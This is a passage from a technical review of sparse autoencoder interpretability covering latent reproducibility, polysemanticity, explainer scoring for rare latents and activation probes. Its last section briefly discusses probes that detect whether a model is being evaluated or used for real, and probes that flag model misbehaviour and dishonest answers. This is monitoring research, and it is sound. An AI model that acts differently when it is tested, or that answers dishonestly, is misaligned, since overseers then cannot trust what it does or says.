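Seed dependence also affects some of the latents that matter most to the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted the next token when they set each one to zero. In five of the ten models they studied, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in a second run. For 50 latents picked at random, the average was 19 to 27.

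The cause was a single direction that accounts for over 90% of the variance in these models' activations. Under the k-largest rule, a dictionary can build that direction from many combinations of partly aligned latents, and each seed leads to a different combination. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, while the share across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. This correctable fault therefore explains most of the disagreement about the most important latents, but most of the remaining disagreement needs another explanation.

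### Hidden polysemanticity

A latent may also have a convincing description and still respond to several unrelated things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. An explainer given only the Socrates examples would describe half of what the latent does. A test on 1,000 random tokens would have a 90% chance of including neither topic, and the description would then get a perfect score by predicting that the latent fires on none of them.

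Zhang and Wang designed a test to catch such cases. A language model is given a latent's description and three excerpts, one each from the latent's low, middle and high activation ranges, and has to rank the excerpts by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the average success rate was between 60% and 65%. Hidden second meanings could explain many of the failures, but so could vague descriptions.

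Zhang and Wang found lower scores among the most dominant latents, those with the largest average share of the total activation on an input. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and a gap remained among latents with similar firing frequencies. The difference was small and did not appear in every type of dictionary. Still, rare latents usually have low dominance, so we would expect the opposite result if polysemanticity were mainly a problem of rare latents.

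They also describe a fault called sharding, which can make latents artificially rare. Several latents add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but fire in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In one sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations usually made the same next word more likely. If a dictionary divides one feature among ten latents, each fires about a tenth as often as the feature occurs, and each latent's description will include a context that may have little to do with what the latent contributes. Zhang and Wang suggest that training terms meant to prevent dead latents may encourage sharding, because sharding keeps more latents in use.

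### Too few active latents

The person who trains a dictionary has to choose roughly how many latents will be active on each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this number has a correct value and that setting it lower spoils the latents. Other researchers have often treated the choice as a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy with no single right answer.

The researchers began with five artificial features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. The fifth feature tended to appear alongside each of the other four. With an average of two active latents, the dictionary learned all five features exactly. The researchers then lowered that average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The dictionary moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the fifth. When the researchers changed the fifth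 feature so that it tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents took on a negative component of it instead.

Mixing lowers reconstruction error because it lets a dictionary partly account for features it has no active latents left to represent. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, the researchers allowed only 5 active latents. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features, so choosing by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. Mixing affected every latent in the trained dictionary, especially those for the most frequent features. Allowing 18 active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

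Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that dictionaries of about 33,000 latents on two small language models work best with around 200 latents active at a time. Many public dictionaries use fewer than 100, which at the same dictionary size means the average latent is active less than half as often. Latents in public dictionaries may therefore be rarely active partly because this number is set too low.

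However, raising the number can reduce agreement between seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it from 32 to 80, the unstable share of latents grew from 5% to 12%, and Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher settings. This may be because the mixing follows correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so dictionaries that are too sparse may learn the same wrong latents. Agreement between seeds is therefore not enough to show that a latent is correct.

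### A faulty latent does not mean a missing feature

The main reply to the second view is that all of these are faults of dictionaries, and a model may have a feature that a particular dictionary represents badly. Absorption is the best example, because the general latent did not activate on "short" even though the probe detected the feature there and the model used it to spell the word. The 20 features in the artificial plane were also real by construction, although most runs failed to reproduce them.

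Unshared latents can look meaningful too. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of distinguishing text that activates the latent from text that doesn't, but the latent had a similarity of only 0.10 to its counterpart in the other dictionary. The score doesn't prove that the feature is real, since descriptions can also score well on models with random weights. But a filter that kept only reproducible latents would discard this one along with meaningless ones.

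Gerasimov and colleagues tried something close to such a filter. They pooled latents from many seeds, built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. But during training, some latents drifted back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

The first view can also explain disagreement between seeds. If a model has a billion rare features and a dictionary has room for a few million, many features will be about equally worth learning, and each run may learn a different subset by chance. Two dictionaries could then share few of their rare latents even if every latent were a real feature. Chanin and colleagues could tell a faulty latent from a missing feature because they had first-letter labels for training a probe, but nobody has such labels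 for most rare latents.

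## Third view: the explainers and their scores fail on rare latents

On the third view, many of the unexplained latents do match features, but the methods researchers use to describe them are flawed. Nobody can study millions of latents by hand, so researchers use language models to write and grade the descriptions. Both tasks need examples of the latent firing, which are scarce for a rare latent. The usual tests also penalize descriptions that are far too broad too little. A rare latent can therefore end up with no description, or with a bad one that has a high score.

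### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published a procedure that many later studies follow. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text, in chunks of 256 tokens, and store the activations of every latent.
2. For each latent, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires.
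3. Show these to an explainer (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B), with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and have it write a short description.
4. Give the description to a scoring model, along with other excerpts, and ask which of them activate the latent.

In their main comparisons, the last step used 100 excerpts that activated the latent, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 that did not. In the detection version of the test, the scoring model judges whether each whole excerpt activates the latent. In the fuzzing version, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scoring model judges whether the right ones are marked.

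*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a smaller version in a standard set of tests for dictionaries. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The explainer reads 15 windows of 21 tokens, ten of them from the latent's strongest firings. It then sees 14 new windows, four that activate the latent and ten random ones, and lists the ones it expects to activate the latent. The score is the share of the 14 windows it classifies correctly. A rare latent will almost never fire in the random windows, so a model that always answered "none" would score about 71% (10 ÷ 14).

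The choice of excerpts affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that excerpts with the strongest firings produced concise, specific descriptions that missed many weaker firings, while excerpts from the whole range could produce descriptions that were too broad. One of their latents fires on phrases such as "will return to" and "circle back". Its description covers prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, which are common in ordinary text.

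More capable explainers may not help much. In the same experiments, descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than Llama's, and both scored about as well as a human's. The researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama, so they may have underestimated Claude. Still, the result suggests that the examples and the tests limit the scores more than the explainer's ability does.

Short excerpts are another limit. A latent may depend on something hundreds of tokens earlier, which a window of 21 or 32 tokens leaves out. Paulo and colleagues expect their procedure to do badly on such latents.

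### Too few examples

The text used to write descriptions may not include any firings of a rare latent, just as a training sample may not include a rare feature. Assuming again that firings are independent, a latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing at all in a sample of that size.

The table gives the expected number of firings, with the chance of finding none in brackets, for three sample sizes that researchers have used:

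| Latent fires on | 2 million tokens | 5 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| one token in 40,000 | 50 (near 0%) | 125 (near 0%) | 250 (near 0%) |
| one token in 1 million | 2 (14%) | 5 (0.7%) | 10 (near 0%) |
| one token in 10 million | 0.2 (82%) | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) |

The average live latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary fires slightly less often than the latent in the first row. Writing a description from 40 excerpts and testing it on 100 others requires at least 140 firings. In ten million tokens, a latent can be expected to fire that often only if it fires more than about once every 71,000 tokens.

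Real firings tend to cluster in a few documents, which makes the shortage worse. If a latent averages one firing per ten million tokens but always fires in clusters of ten, a sample of ten million tokens has a 90% chance of containing no firings at all. Clustering also means that forty excerpts may come from only four documents. If all four are hospital newsletters, the explainer may describe a latent for a rare disease as one for hospital newsletters. Test excerpts from the same four documents would not expose the mistake.

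The type of text matters as well as the amount. Paulo and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,000 latents. In their first sample, 15% of the latents never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With longer chunks of 1,024 tokens, which matched the dictionary's training, only 5% never fired. With text closer to the training data, only 1% never fired, even with the short chunks, and 15% fired fewer than 200 times. Most of the latents that seemed dead in the first sample therefore do fire on text closer to the training data.

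### Latents that the averages leave out

Researchers often exclude latents with too few examples. This is reasonable, because nobody can test a description without examples, but a published average score may then not cover the rarest latents.

*DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies dictionaries to diffusion language models, filters out latents estimated to activate fewer than 15 times in five million tokens. The setting is called the "dead latent threshold", but it also removes latents that activate as many as 14 times. If firings were independent, a latent that fires once in a million tokens would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing the filter.

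In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) kept only latents that fired in at least 15 excerpts from two million tokens. They also shortened each latent's excerpts to about 21 tokens and dropped latents that stopped firing on more than a tenth of them. Together, the filters removed 51% of the latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, and 79% in those with about a million. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this favours common latents and may miss important rare ones.

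Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, kept only latents that exceeded an activation strength of 15 and had at least four active contexts in ten million tokens, and counted all of these as interpretable. In an ordinary dictionary of 16,384 latents that used the k-largest rule, 97% fired at least once but only 2,916, or 18%, passed the filter. GPT-4o rated a sample of 100 latents from this dictionary for clarity, and the average was 4.15 out of 5. If the sample came from the latents that had passed, as the order of the steps suggests, the rating does not cover the other 82%. Some of those may fire often but too weakly to pass.

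These exclusions make it hard to compare dictionaries of different widths. Tian and colleagues' filters removed far more latents from the widest dictionaries, which are meant to reach rare features. If rare latents have worse descriptions, a wider dictionary could keep a good average score even as a smaller share of its latents had good descriptions.

### Why broad descriptions score well

Suppose a latent fires in 0.001% of contexts. Its description fits every one of them, but it fits 1% of all contexts. On a balanced test, with equal numbers of firing and non-firing contexts, a scoring model that follows the description gets all of the firing contexts and 99% of the others right, for an accuracy of 99.5%.

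In a million ordinary contexts, the description fits 10,000 and the latent fires in 10 of those. The description's precision, the share of matching contexts in which the latent fires, is therefore 0.1%.

This precision equals the latent's sensitivity to the described concept. The balanced test doesn't reveal the low sensitivity because it includes few of the contexts where the concept is present but the latent is inactive.

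A better description also scores only slightly higher on this test. One that fitted 0.1% of contexts rather than 1% would have ten times the precision, but its accuracy would rise only from 99.5% to 99.95%. With 100 non-firing excerpts, the two descriptions would differ by about one answer. With the ten random windows in SAEBench, the broader description would get a perfect score about 90% of the time.

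The numbers in this example are realistic. Paulo and colleagues note that a latent's activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant ones. A tester would need around 100,000 non-firing contexts per latent to detect false matches as rare as the firings in the example. Paulo and colleagues estimated that running detection on 100 contexts per latent would cost $588 for 100,000 latents. At that price, 100,000 contexts would cost about $6 per latent, or $6 million for a dictionary of a million latents.

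An easier remedy is to test each description on excerpts that nearly match it but don't make the latent fire. Paulo and colleagues agree that the selection of non-firing excerpts needs work. Researchers could also do without descriptions, as in the intruder tests of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), or weight scores by how often latents fire.

Balanced tests catch the broadest descriptions. One description in Paulo and colleagues' examples covered nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which would fit almost any sentence. That description scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The tests are much worse at catching a description that fits one context in 100 when the latent fires in one in 100,000.

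### Latents that stay silent

Several groups have measured sensitivity directly. In 2024, Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in all, for relevance to the four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had used to showcase latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers then checked whether the matching latent fired anywhere in the relevant snippets.

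They found too few relevant snippets to measure anything for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. It was one of the best-known latents in the field, and many people write about the bridge. Most rare latents would need far more text.

The other three latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not fire in most of the snippets where their concept was present. The brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about how axons grow in the central nervous system, which Claude had rated 10 out of 10 for relevance. Other latents sometimes fired where these did not. One tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often in places the brain sciences latent missed. The researchers presented this as preliminary work, but it suggests that the short labels were too broad, since each latent covered only part of its named concept and several together covered more of it.

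When a latent doesn't activate on text that fits its description, the description may be too broad, or the latent may fail to activate on text that resembles its examples. Tian and colleagues designed their test to isolate the second problem. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a latent, but no description, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They defined sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated the latent.

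Average sensitivity was 92% to 94% in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 85% to 87% in those with about a million. In one of the million-latent dictionaries, 1,347 of the latents tested had a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

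These sensitivities are much higher than those in the Anthropic experiment. The two experiments used different dictionaries, and Anthropic measured only three latents. But we would expect this contrast if many latents respond reliably to something narrower than their labels. Tian and colleagues found another sign of this in early trials. When they added automatic descriptions to the prompts, the new texts became less likely to activate the latents, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

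They also found errors in the other direction. Most latents with high sensitivity but low description scores looked interpretable when the researchers inspected them. This is some of the most direct evidence for the third view, because the automatic procedure failed to capture a clear pattern. However, all of these latents had passed the filters, so they were not among the rarest. Among the latents that passed, sensitivity barely correlated with firing frequency (−0.06).

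In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it, and found a large difference between rare and common latents. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 12,288 latents that kept the 128 largest activations, rare latents stayed active 58% of the time and common ones 96%. On a larger held-out set of texts, rare latents stayed active 47% of the time.

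They trace much of this to the k-largest rule. A latent that barely ranks among the k largest can drop out when a small change in wording lifts others above it. Latents closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents by about 15 percentage points, while the width of the dictionary made little difference. A training method that keeps active latents ranked above competing ones raised sensitivity on the held-back texts from 47% to 56%, but it did not help on Gemma 2 9B.

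Huang and colleagues use "rare" unusually broadly, for latents active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors. They leave rarer latents out of these averages because there is too little data. Even a latent at the bottom of that range is active 200 times as often as the average live latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Some of the drop may also be correct behaviour, since a latent that detects a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

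The two sets of results conflict on what lowers sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries and higher when more latents were active at once, even after they controlled for frequency. The groups used different kinds of test text and covered different ranges of frequency, so it is unclear which pattern would hold for latents that fire once in a million tokens.

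### High scores for untrained models

A good score may also be weak evidence of what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They then used the fuzzing test to score the descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary.

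In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that used fresh random noise as the input for each token scored close to chance, so the test did not produce high scores for everything.

One likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. Every "dog" in the input starts out as the same vector, and random layers can turn that vector into another that is fairly consistent. A dictionary can then learn a latent that fires on "dog", and the description "the word dog" will be correct. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that random networks can preserve this kind of sparse input structure, and may even strengthen it.

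Other evidence limits this result. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low scores. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess where dictionaries extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference between their trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random models, latents at every depth tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, activation was spread over more tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those latents represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can fail to show what more dictionaries learn from trained models, not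 that they learn nothing more.

Description scores therefore can't settle the dispute between the second and third views. A high score is evidence that a description predicts when a latent fires, but not that the latent matches a feature the model learned. A low score could come from a meaningless latent or from a bad description of a meaningful one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely run the same analysis on a randomised network and report how far their findings exceed that baseline. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show parts of a dead salmon's brain responding to human emotions. The paper also suggests comparisons with partly trained models, which could help show when a pattern appears during training. A fair baseline for rare latents would need latents from the randomised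 network that activate about as often.

### Describing a latent by its effect

Some latents may have poor descriptions because the explainer looks only at the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, but those places have no simple property in common. The description based on activating text scored only 0.6 on detection, although the latent's effect was easy to describe.

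To score descriptions of effects, they have the model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the latent forced on. A scoring model then measures how much more probable the description becomes after it has read the altered text:

score = average of [log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | normal text)]

A positive score means that the altered text fits the description better. Forcing a latent hard enough can make the output almost fixed, and therefore easy to describe, so the researchers compare latents only when the interventions shift the model's predictions by the same amount.

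Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher effect scores on average. Many latents had effects that were easy to put into words, even though an ordinary explainer would have failed to describe those latents. Latents from a trained dictionary also had higher effect scores than latents from a random one. These results support the third view by showing that some latents seem meaningless only because researchers looked at their inputs rather than their effects.

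The method could be especially useful for rare latents because it doesn't require natural examples. A researcher can force a latent on in any prompt, even if it never fired in ten million tokens. But the method shows only what the latent does, not when it fires. A latent forced on in an unusual setting may also behave differently from one that fires naturally.

Ordinary description scores predict these effects poorly. Wang and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries on three models and ranked them twice, once by average description score and once by how well their latents could steer a model's output. The two rankings correlated only weakly, at 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When they selected the latents that changed the model's next-token predictions most, the correlation fell to about zero.

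## Are rarer latents really harder to explain?

All three views depend on the assumption that latents get harder to explain as they get rarer. Few studies have measured this, and their results conflict. In one language model, descriptions got worse as latents fired more often, but in a family of vision models, the latents that fired more often were clearer. Both results could be right if the hardest latents to explain are the dense ones and the very rare ones, such as those in the ultralow density cluster.

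### Scores in language models

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most direct measurement. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. An explainer described each latent, and a language model used the description to estimate how strongly the latent would fire in new excerpts. The score was the rank correlation between the estimated and true strengths. At every level of sparsity, latents that fired more often scored lower on average.

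This comparison held the model, layer, dictionary width and scoring method fixed, but not the difficulty of the test. When the excerpts where a latent doesn't fire are chosen at random, a rare latent can score well even if its description is far too broad. A latent that fires on 30% of all tokens fires on some tokens in a sentence and not on others, so its description has to be much more exact. Part of the trend may therefore come from easier tests for rare latents.

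Paulo and colleagues also found no sign that rarity lowers scores. They compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Both had roughly 30 to 70 latents active per token, so the average latent in the wider one fired about an eighth as often. Yet the wider dictionary had higher median scores on detection (0.74 vs. 0.70) and fuzzing (0.76 vs. 0.73). But 30% of its latents fired too rarely to supply 200 examples, compared with about 10% in the narrower one, so its scores probably leave out more of the rarest latents.

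### Why very frequent latents can be hard to describe

A latent that fires on 10% of tokens fires about a million times in a sample of ten million, so its explainer has plenty of examples. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that such latents are still hard to interpret from the text that activates them. It also presents good evidence that they reflect something real in the model.

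The researchers found the subspace spanned by the dense latents in a dictionary for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. If dense latents were only a by-product of training, they should have come back in both cases.

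Some of these latents seem to track the model's own state. About 40% of the dense latents in that dictionary point partly into directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions less spread out over the possible next tokens, so the pair appears to help regulate the model's confidence. An explainer that looks for a shared topic in the activating text would miss this.

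Other dense latents seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. One pair of latents appeared to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, the researchers pushed the model towards one latent of a pair and asked a language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. Across 11 pairs, the language model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers could not rule out a general meaning too abstract to recognize. But if the meaning depends on the text, an explainer that pools excerpts from forty documents will find no common theme, even if it is given more excerpts.

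### Weighting scores by frequency

The usual average counts every latent once, so a few hundred dense latents barely affect it, even if several of them are active on every token. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

weighted score = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

Here pᵢ is the activation frequency of latent i and sᵢ is its description score. The result is the expected score when we pick a firing at random, rather than a latent.

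The two averages can differ greatly. A hypothetical dictionary might have 99,000 latents that each fire on one token in 100,000 and have descriptions that score 1, plus 1,000 latents that each fire on half of all tokens and have descriptions that score 0. The ordinary average would be 0.99. The weighted average would be about 0.002, because the rare latents together contribute about one firing per token and the frequent ones contribute 500.

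In the Google DeepMind experiments, the ordinary averages showed no clear pattern as more latents were active at once, but the weighted averages fell in nearly every type of dictionary. Smith and colleagues also tried a training penalty that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. It removed most of the very frequent latents and tended to raise the weighted average. But they warn that the penalty may simply have split each uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable.

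The weighted average gives rare latents too little weight for an auditor interested in rare contexts. A latent that fires once in a million tokens counts a hundred-thousandth as much as one that fires on 10% of them, so a dictionary could get an excellent weighted score even if none of its rare latents were explained. Separate scores for each frequency range would be more useful than either average.

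### Evidence from vision models

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found the opposite trend in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They trained dictionaries of 30,000 latents on four versions of CLIP and used another vision model to score how clear each latent's concept was. Latents that fired on more images had clearer concepts on average. Clarity correlated less with how often a latent fired than with how strongly it fired, measured by its five strongest activations.

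These scores used the 20 most strongly activating images for every latent, so rarer latents had as many examples as common ones, but their examples may have been worse. If a latent fires on only 25 images, its top 20 will include some of its weakest firings. If it fires on 2,500 images, its top 20 are the strongest 0.8%. Weak firings tend to be less specific, so the rarer latent could look less clear even if the two were equally clear at the same strength.

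The vision result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from Gemma. With 64 latents active at a time, the average CLIP latent fires on about 0.2% of images, far below the 10% at which a latent counts as dense. If clarity peaks at intermediate frequencies, it could fall with frequency in a dictionary with many dense latents and rise in one with mostly rare latents. Testing this would require scoring latents across the whole range of frequencies in the same way, preferably within one model.

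### Testing a latent without a description

All the description scores so far depend on both the latent and the explainer. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* removes the explainer with a test called intruder detection. A judge reads five short excerpts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the fifth, the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In each trial, the four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the score is averaged over all the tenths.

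The researchers themselves judged 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They picked the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the latents in much the same order (correlation 0.85) but were mostly lower than the human scores.

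If a latent does well on the intruder test but has a poor description score, its excerpts share a recognizable pattern that the explainer failed to put into words. This would support the third view. If it does poorly on both, a better explainer working from the same excerpts probably wouldn't help. Failing the intruder test doesn't prove that the latent is meaningless, because the excerpts are only 32 tokens long and may leave out what activated it. A latent with a clear effect but no simple trigger, like the one for words about reputation, could also fail.

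The judge can also be the source of error. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and tested it on 20 latents with known meanings. With answers limited to 16 tokens, the judge was right only 17% of the time, which is below chance. With a limit of 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time.

Intruder detection suits rare latents because each trial needs only four firings. Covering every tenth of the activation range takes 40 firings, compared with 140 for Paulo and colleagues' procedure. But the SmolLM2 results are broken down by activation strength, not frequency, so they don't show whether rare latents do worse.

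Jedryszek and Crook come closer to a comparison by frequency. They studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, using a dictionary that works on amino acids instead of tokens. Their first experiment happened to use latents from a high-frequency band. They report that almost none of these was crisply interpretable, but give no figures. They then tested 141 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, and only 17 (12%) reached an intruder score of 50%.

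This suggests that frequent latents were harder to interpret in Boltz-1 too, but it is weak evidence about very rare ones. The dictionary has 2,048 latents with 256 active at a time, so the average latent is active at 12.5% of positions. The judge also relied mainly on which amino acids the latent had marked. A simple rule that used only those amino acids got 36% of trials right, against the judge's 34%. A latent that is active at a large share of positions can't be specific to one amino acid, so the test is probably biased against frequent latents, whatever they represent.

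### Other differences between rare and common latents

A link between frequency and interpretability could also come from something else that varies with frequency, such as reproducibility across training seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more seeds had higher description scores on average, although many that appeared in only one dictionary also scored well. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, stable latents also fired more often on average than unstable ones, so comparing latents by frequency may partly mean comparing them by reproducibility. Comparing latents within one frequency band partly separates the two. Jedryszek and Crook found that 53% of the more reproducible latents in their single band passed the intruder test, compared with 6.5% of the others. A latent's preference for a single amino acid predicted passing even better than reproducibility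 did.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted latents into frequency bands in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, but they measured how predictable the latents were rather than how interpretable. They used 10,000 chatbot responses and a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B. For each latent, they trained a classifier to predict whether the latent had fired in a response, using a single vector that summarised the response's meaning. They needed the bands because a rarer latent gives the classifier fewer positive examples and lowers the score that guessing would get.

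Within every band, some latents were much more predictable than others. The researchers compared descriptions for samples of the most and least predictable latents and found no significant difference in quality, so predictability can't be used to measure how easy a latent is to explain. The researchers also dropped latents with fewer than ten activations in the test set of 2,000 responses, so every latent they kept had fired in at least one test response in 200. Such cut-offs are common. Smith and colleagues say their team's earlier evaluations used one, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* drops latents that have no firings left once their strongest examples are set aside.

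### Giving common and rare latents the same number of examples

Researchers could test the effect of scarcity by treating common latents as if they were rare. Suppose a rare latent has 20 known firings. The explainer would see ten of them, and the other ten would be for scoring. It would also see just ten firings of a common latent, even though thousands were available. If C(n) is the average score of common latents when the explainer sees n excerpts, and R(n) is the same for rare latents, then:

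C(40) − R(10) = [C(40) − C(10)] + [C(10) − R(10)]

C(40) − R(10) is the gap between a common latent with the usual 40 excerpts and a rare latent with only ten. C(40) − C(10) is the part caused by giving the explainer fewer excerpts. C(10) − R(10) is the gap that remains when both kinds of latent have ten excerpts, so a shortage of excerpts can't be the cause. The rare latents might not match features, for instance, or their concepts might be harder to put into words.

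For a fair comparison, the excerpts for common and rare latents should cover the same range of activation strengths, which the CLIP experiment did not ensure. They should also come from a similar number of documents, because ten excerpts from one newsletter give an explainer less information than ten from different sources. The excerpts that don't activate the latent should closely resemble those that do, so that the test is equally hard for both kinds of latent.

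Paulo and colleagues have measured the first of the two parts. They varied the number of excerpts for more than 500 latents, each common enough to supply another 100 firings for scoring. The median scores were:

| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Cutting the excerpts from 40 to 10 lowered the median score by only 0.03. Random descriptions scored 0.51 on both tests, so the explainer kept nearly nine-tenths of its advantage over them. So if rare latents with ten varied excerpts have much worse descriptions than common ones, a shortage of excerpts is unlikely to be the main reason. The result doesn't extend to latents with only two or three known firings, where the shortage could matter much more.

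Paulo and colleagues did not split these scores by frequency, and the other studies don't report C(10) − R(10) either, so its value is unknown. Even a large remaining gap could come from scarcity at an earlier stage, because the dictionary may have had too few training examples to learn the latent properly, as the first view holds. Researchers could test this by removing most mentions of a common concept from the dictionary's training text and checking whether the resulting latent becomes as hard to explain as a naturally rare one. The model would be unchanged, so any added difficulty would come from the dictionary.

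Researchers can answer part of this question with artificial data, because they decide how often each feature occurs. SynthSAEBench and the experiments by Vafaii and colleagues both use such data, and can show directly whether a dictionary recovers rare features worse than common ones. But their data are activation vectors with no corresponding text, so they can't be used to test an explainer, which works from text. To test the explainer as well, researchers would need a language model trained on text with concepts planted at chosen frequencies. They would then know how many examples of each concept the text contained and what a correct description would be.

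## Probes for rare behaviour: few examples and low base rates

Dictionaries and explainers need text in which a feature occurs, but a researcher training a probe can write the examples. If a situation comes up once in a billion tokens, the researcher can write 200 prompts that describe it and 200 similar ones that don't, and train the probe on those. The model still has to represent the situation for the probe to detect it.

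Training a probe on written examples requires naming the property in advance. The examples may also differ from real ones in irrelevant ways, and the probe may learn those differences instead of the property. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes this problem in probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used for real. The standard probe had learned what benchmark prompts look like, so it classified over 94% of one set of real-use prompts as tests because they had a benchmark's format. Probes trained on data in which format and context varied separately learned to distinguish tests from real use.

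### Training on a handful of real examples

A company might have only three real examples of its model misbehaving but millions of normal transcripts. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a large supply of negative examples helps when positives are scarce. They trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma 2 9B's activations and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B's. Some probes got equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while others got the same few positives with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

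The researchers scored the probes by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

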